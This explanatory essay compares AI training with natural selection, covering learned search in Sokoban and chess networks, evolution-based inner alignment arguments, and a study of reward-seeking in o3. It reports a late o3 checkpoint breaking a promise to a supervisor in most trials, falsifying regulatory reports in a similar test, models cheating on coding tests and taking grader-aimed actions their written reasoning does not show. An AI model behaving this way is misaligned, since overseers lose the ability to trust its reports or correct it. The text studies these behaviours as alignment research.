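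When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps at the start of each level, the plans they decoded also became steadily more accurate. The network became able to use this extra time to solve additional levels at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network keeps separate grids of numbers for pushing up, down, left and right. A high number on a square means that a box there will go in that grid's direction. The network's connections extend each route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it.

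Erasing the stored values in the 59 grids that hold these routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other grids. Taufeeque and colleagues then made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This allowed the network to solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers now exist. The evidence for search is strong, since the network builds several routes, drops bad ones and keeps the one with the highest numbers. Whether the network explicitly represents an objective is less clear. Training penalized every step, but the numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes only because they reach their targets first.

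The Sokoban setup meets several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor search. The levels vary widely, and the network can store partial results and return to them. The network's designers chose that structure, so the result doesn't show how often search would arise in other networks. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network, but consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

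### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The evidence from chess is less clear. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, but researchers can study the network alone. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues gave the network puzzles it had solved and replaced its activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's second move would land often had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The network was therefore using information about later moves.

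*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the chess network it studied can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How the network looks ahead varies greatly from position to position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculations for different candidate moves and found that they run largely in parallel.

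The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the preferred move at each of the network's 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked in these puzzles much as it did in the solved ones. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the later layers favored safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

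The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose, so a search that compared the two moves by this estimate would have picked the right one. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%, although even the shallowest proper search would have found the checkmate.

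Leela's network is therefore better described as a player with strong habits and some look-ahead than as a search program. In these puzzles, habits that are usually helpful cancel some of the gains from look-ahead. The toy model doesn't allow for this conflict because it adds the bits from habits and look-ahead together.

### Reasoning written out as text

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out their work before they answer. A model may try one way of solving an equation, find a mistake and start again. This procedure developed through training and was not written by programmers, so it could be the clearest case of learned search in widely used systems.

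Whether search carried out in written text counts as mesa-optimization depends on what we count as the system, because Hubinger and colleagues require the search to happen inside it. A language model produces one token each time it runs, and most of the search may be spread over thousands of runs. The written work is outside the system if we define the system as a single run of the network, but inside if we include the text produced so far, which serves as the system's memory. The wider definition suits the toy model better, because a bit of search improves the answer just as much if the model stores its intermediate steps as text.

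This choice greatly affects how much search we think training has produced. Ord estimates that one early reasoning model could productively use about 30 times as much text as the model it probably came from. Epoch AI agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, and adds that this training doesn't seem to fit many more steps of reasoning into a single run. Reinforcement learning has therefore greatly increased search on the wider definition, but may have changed it little on the narrower one.

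Best-of-n sampling also uses more computation, but a programmer hard-codes its search. A model that tries a second method on its own has learned to search. Many products use both kinds of search.

The other requirement is an objective. Suppose someone asks a model for the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin that arrives before noon. The model lists four trains, rejects two that arrive too late and picks the cheaper of the other two. This is a search with an explicit objective, but the objective came from the user and will be different in the next conversation. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with objectives that come from training. A reasoning model might also have an objective from training, such as a preference for whatever a grader would accept, but solving the train problem doesn't reveal it.

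Taufeeque and colleagues think it is unresolved whether current AI agents internally optimize for a goal. Researchers can examine part of this question with the kind of test that worked in Sokoban. They can change a plan that a model has written, let the model continue, and see whether its actions follow the new plan or the old one.

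## What the comparison adds to inner alignment arguments

A model that searches for plans could pursue a different objective from the one used to score it in training. Inner alignment is the match between these two objectives. The best-known reason to expect a mismatch is that natural selection seems to have produced one in people.

### The argument from evolution

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favored fitness, strongly and for a very long time.
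2. The people it produced pursue other things, such as good food, sex, friendship and status.
3. Once people could invent things, they found new ways to pursue those goals much faster than natural selection could correct them.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
5. A capable enough AI may therefore pursue something other than its training objective, and do so faster than its developers can correct it.

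Yudkowsky made the first two points in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He argued that optimizing very hard for an exact, simple score doesn't make that score the resulting mind's goal, and he gave humans as the example. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, added the third point in an essay the same year. Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does, and he calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn".

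Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of sweeteners. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI won't want what its developers trained it for, and that the developers have little hope of predicting what it will want instead.

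The example supports the claim about mismatch better than the claim about prediction. A careful observer of early humans might have guessed that they would like sweet things, but guessing how they would act on that taste once they had chemistry would have been much harder.

### Whether fitness was a target

In a 2023 essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objected to the first step. Selection may favor finches with big beaks that can crack hard seeds during a drought, then favor small beaks again after a few wet years. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a beak at a given time. It isn't a trait that selection increases in every generation, and selection can even lower a population's average fitness, as the yeast example showed. If natural selection never had a target, people can't be an example of agents that missed it.

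A reward works a lot like fitness, even though programmers write down the loss or reward used in training. The reward determines how much each update strengthens whatever the model just did, but nothing in the update puts a description of the reward into the model. Alex Turner made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. For example, a model can learn to write correct code without representing the tests that score it.

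Sotala's objection therefore makes the two processes look more alike. It also weakens any expectation that training will produce a model whose goal is its own score. The argument from evolution does not require a target, only a process that kept what scored well for a long time.

### Whether people missed it

Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans are a great success by the measure evolution selects for, the number of copies of their genes. The human population has grown from perhaps a few million before farming to more than eight billion, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand. A developer who wanted as many copies of human genes as possible would be largely satisfied with this result.

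The usual reply is that population size measures what people achieved rather than what they were pursuing. The population grew largely because of better food and medicine, which people wanted for their own sake. Birth rates have fallen now that people can have sex without having children. In more than half of all countries, women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. Few men donate sperm, although it is an easy way to leave many descendants.

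The reply is right about goals, which are what inner alignment concerns. But Cannell's point matters for judging how much harm mismatched goals cause. The mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness did little visible harm to fitness for some 300,000 years, and people have had modern contraception for only two or three generations.

Natural selection may also correct it. Suppose an inherited wish for a large family starts in 1% of people and doubles the number of children they have. The odds of having the wish then double every generation, so half of all people have it after about seven generations, or 170 years. In reality it would take longer, because children only partly inherit such wishes. That is fast for natural selection, but technology went from the telegraph to the internet in the last 170 years. The third step of the argument depends on this difference in speed.

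### Pope's ratio

Pope accepts that human abilities grew suddenly but thinks the cause was specific to evolution. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and progress sped up when learning began to accumulate across generations.

Pope supports this with a calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then

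2 × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Natural selection updates the genome once per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes into culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates in that time. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts steps, and one step can supply far more information than another, so we can redo it in bits. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about two bits a second while learning. Over 20 years without sleep, that comes to 1.26 billion bits, which happens to equal Pope's number of updates. Estimates of what natural selection adds per generation range from one bit to about 10,000 bits, the latter from MacKay's model of sexual reproduction. Hledík and colleagues'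 bound allows 600 bits in one case.

| Bits from selection per generation | One lifetime of learning | Culture that keeps 1 part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion times as many | 130,000 times as many |
| 600 | 2.1 million times as many | 210 times as many |
| 10,000 | 130,000 times as many | 13 times as many |

Pope's figure of a billion could therefore be 10,000 times too high. Some bits also matter less than others, as a remembered phone number does compared with a gene that helps build the eye. On the other hand, the table counts only one person's learning, while a culture can pool what many people learned. Learning is faster than selection in every row, so Pope's explanation still holds, but the exact ratio gives it little support.

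Pope next claims that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They spend most of their computation on training one large model directly, not on an outer search over millions of small learners that they then delete. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its abilities using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer loop. One, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

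Pope writes that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope considers evolution a poor guide to AI safety because its setup was unusually dangerous.

Reasoning models, which appeared after Pope's essay, come somewhat closer to this structure. A model may write 10,000 tokens while working on a math problem, and the training system then scores the attempt, updates the model and discards the text. But 10,000 inner steps per attempt is far fewer than a billion. The update can also change how likely the model is to repeat each step, whereas natural selection can't pass a hunter's experience to her children through their genes. The next attempt starts from the updated model, while a child starts almost from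 scratch. The resemblance grows as tasks get longer, and agents that leave notes for later agents to build on would have something like a culture.

Pope doesn't rule out sudden progress, which could come from AI systems speeding up AI research or gathering their own training data. Pope considers the second riskier because the feedback might move a model away from human values. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, using existing systems.

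Pope lists eight alignment methods and eleven capability advances, such as better optimizers and more efficient ways to train on many chips, as evidence that alignment methods can keep working as capabilities improve. Pope expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any method and proposes testing random pairs. The experiment is sensible, but most of these advances only make training more efficient or stable. Soares is worried about a model that becomes able to do things its developers never tested, and changing the optimizer wouldn't reveal much about that.

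### What corresponds to training

The fourth step faces the earlier objection that natural selection sets up learning rules and doesn't produce finished minds. Pope extends this objection to the evidence from human behavior. Developers worry about training a model in one environment and then using it in another. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two systems of the same design that learned from different data, rather than one trained system in two environments. The difference in their behavior therefore doesn't show what happens when a trained model is used in a new environment.

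That is right about what people learn, but they also share some things they didn't have to learn. Hunter-gatherers liked the taste of sugar, and so do office workers, who can now get sweetness without calories from sucralose. On this view, natural selection resembles a developer who writes a reward function, and the reward for sweetness was a poor stand-in for nutrition. AI developers can also write a reward that is a poor stand-in for what they want, but that is a different problem from a learner that pursues something other than its reward.

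Learning within a lifetime gives an example of that second problem. Many people would refuse heroin even though they believe it would feel wonderful, because they care about their families and their work. Reward helped teach them to care about those things, but they don't pursue reward for its own sake. An AI might likewise end up caring about whatever its training rewarded, which could be good or bad depending on what that was. Pope thinks lifetime learning is a better comparison than evolution, but adds in a footnote that this is only because evolution is such a poor one.

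The fourth step has some mathematical support. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and reinforcement learning with similar equations. Strategies with higher fitness become more common under natural selection, and a reinforcement learning agent becomes more likely to choose actions with a higher Q-value, the total reward it expects to follow from an action. The equations describe how a strategy spreads, whether it is an instinct, a habit or a long-term plan, so we can't infer from their similarity what kind of goals training will produce.

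### How often correction happens

None of the five steps requires natural selection and people to share a scale of optimization power.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Selection strongly favored fitness | A measure of selection on its own objective |
| People pursue other things | Evidence of what people choose |
| People outpaced correction | The speed of change relative to the speed of correction |
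| Training resembles selection | Similar mechanisms |
| An AI may outpace its developers | The same two speeds, for that AI and those developers |

Suppose a gardener trims a hedge every four weeks, and the neighbor's fence is 30 centimeters from the trimmed hedge. If the hedge grows 5 centimeters a week, it never reaches the fence. If it grows 10 centimeters a week, the gardener has to trim it more often than every three weeks. Counting the bits of optimization that went into the hedge and the gardener wouldn't help the gardener decide how often to trim.

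For an AI, correction comes too late if

time needed to do irreversible harm < time to notice + time to respond

Natural selection is slow on both counts, because it responds only through births and deaths over many generations. Developers can update a model many times a day during training and restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. This large advantage shrinks once people are using the model, because an agent can send an email or delete a database in seconds. A more powerful optimizer may well need less time to do harm, but timing agents on realistic tasks would estimate that time more directly than comparing their bits of optimization with evolution's.

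Frequent correction also works only if good and bad behavior receive different scores, because no number of updates will fix a difference that never affects the score.

### Right behavior for the wrong reason

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but an agent trying to go right would have earned the same reward as one trying to get the coin. Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem.

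That remedy may not work for a model that pursues the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If those beliefs are correct, a reward-seeker gets the same score as a model that sincerely wants to help. More training tasks don't distinguish the two as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

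The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. The team used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, which would have been easier, because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test.

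The documents had to put two authorities in conflict. In early trials with one authority, the models tended to assume that the others shared its preference. For each pair, Højmark and colleagues calculated

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ is how often the model's code has some feature when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does when the other authority prefers it. If a model used double quotation marks 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 2.2. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

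Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. They attributed this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

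They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 reasoning model for capability, with no safety training. They made 36 retrained versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and six pairs of authorities. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew over the run, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European Union law. The gaps between those other authorities changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

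Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the team retrained it, so the documents about finishing tasks didn't make it dishonest. The documents about honesty made it keep its promise, even though they also included the claim that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished no matter what. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports produced similar results.

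Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed some of this. On tests the team designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, cheating raised the average difference in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

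The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the models that companies release usually receive safety training as well. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That study was a course project, and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result is a reason not to generalize from o3 to every model.

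The o3 result is also nearly the opposite of what happened to people. The human equivalent of a reward-seeker would be someone who wants as many descendants as possible, and natural selection produced few such people. One likely reason is that o3 could learn what a grader is from the text it trained on, while our ancestors had no concept of genes that selection could have turned into a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion may still hold, since a grader's approval is only a stand-in for what developers want. But someone who took the comparison with evolution literally would have expected training to produce a model indifferent to its score.

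### How traits spread during training

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward is useful in almost any task. Others are developing a more general theory of which traits training favors. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, starts from the idea that a model contains many patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions, and that selection strengthens or weakens their influence.

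In the simplest case, this works the same way as natural selection. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If its developers train it to imitate only its successful attempts, the share of attempts that include such reasoning rises to about 27%. This is the same increase as for the striped snails, because the ratio of success rates is also three to two.

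Policy gradient, the usual method of reinforcement learning, gives a different result. Let p be the share of attempts that show a trait and g the amount by which the trait raises the expected reward. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the trait, each step of size η raises that parameter by ηgp(1 − p) on average. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The two processes therefore compare as follows, where s is the trait's advantage in fitness:

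- Natural selection: change in p = s × p(1 − p)
- Policy gradient: change in p = ηg × p²(1 − p)²

The extra factor makes rare traits spread very slowly. Under natural selection, a trait that starts at 0.1% takes 1.5 times as long to reach half the population as one that starts at 1%, compared with 9.4 times as long under this simple version of policy gradient. Some versions of the method remove the extra factor, and real traits depend on many parameters, so these figures only illustrate how much the starting point can matter.

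*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety group Geodesic, also studies how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning strengthens, including cases where traits that are already common gain the most. If such effects are large in practice, developers can influence what reinforcement learning strengthens by shaping a model's habits beforehand, a kind of control that has no parallel in natural selection.

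*Physics of RL* examines when reward-seeking will beat habits that work in only one task. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start and the task-specific habit doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win after starting out worse if the model gets better at it fast enough. With many tasks, it may have another advantage. If a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 50 games, it gets only 20 attempts to learn the tricks of each game, but it can practice working out what a grader rewards in all 1,000.

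In this model, enough variety can make even a very rare tendency toward reward-seeking take over. The number of tasks required grows roughly as a power of the tendency's rarity. For example, if a tendency that is ten times rarer needs three times as many tasks, one that is 100 times rarer needs nine times as many. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, varied environments favored search for much the same reason: a general method is useful in all of them.

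The result depends on several assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. The model assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. The result also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter points out that the model leaves out the extra work reward-seeking can involve. If thinking about the grader only adds work on top of ordinary skill, training should favor the skill alone. The same commenter notes that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful in many tasks, so training on varied tasks can favor general abilities unrelated to reward-seeking.

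Testing such predictions requires a way to measure what makes a trait spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing these training pressures, and verify it on several models and training setups. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

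Explaining why a bad trait became common during training could help developers deal with its cause instead of penalizing the trait whenever they notice it. For example, if a model learned to think about graders mainly in tasks where it could open the grading script, developers could hide the script. But explaining why a trait became common doesn't establish how the model will behave when nobody is grading it.
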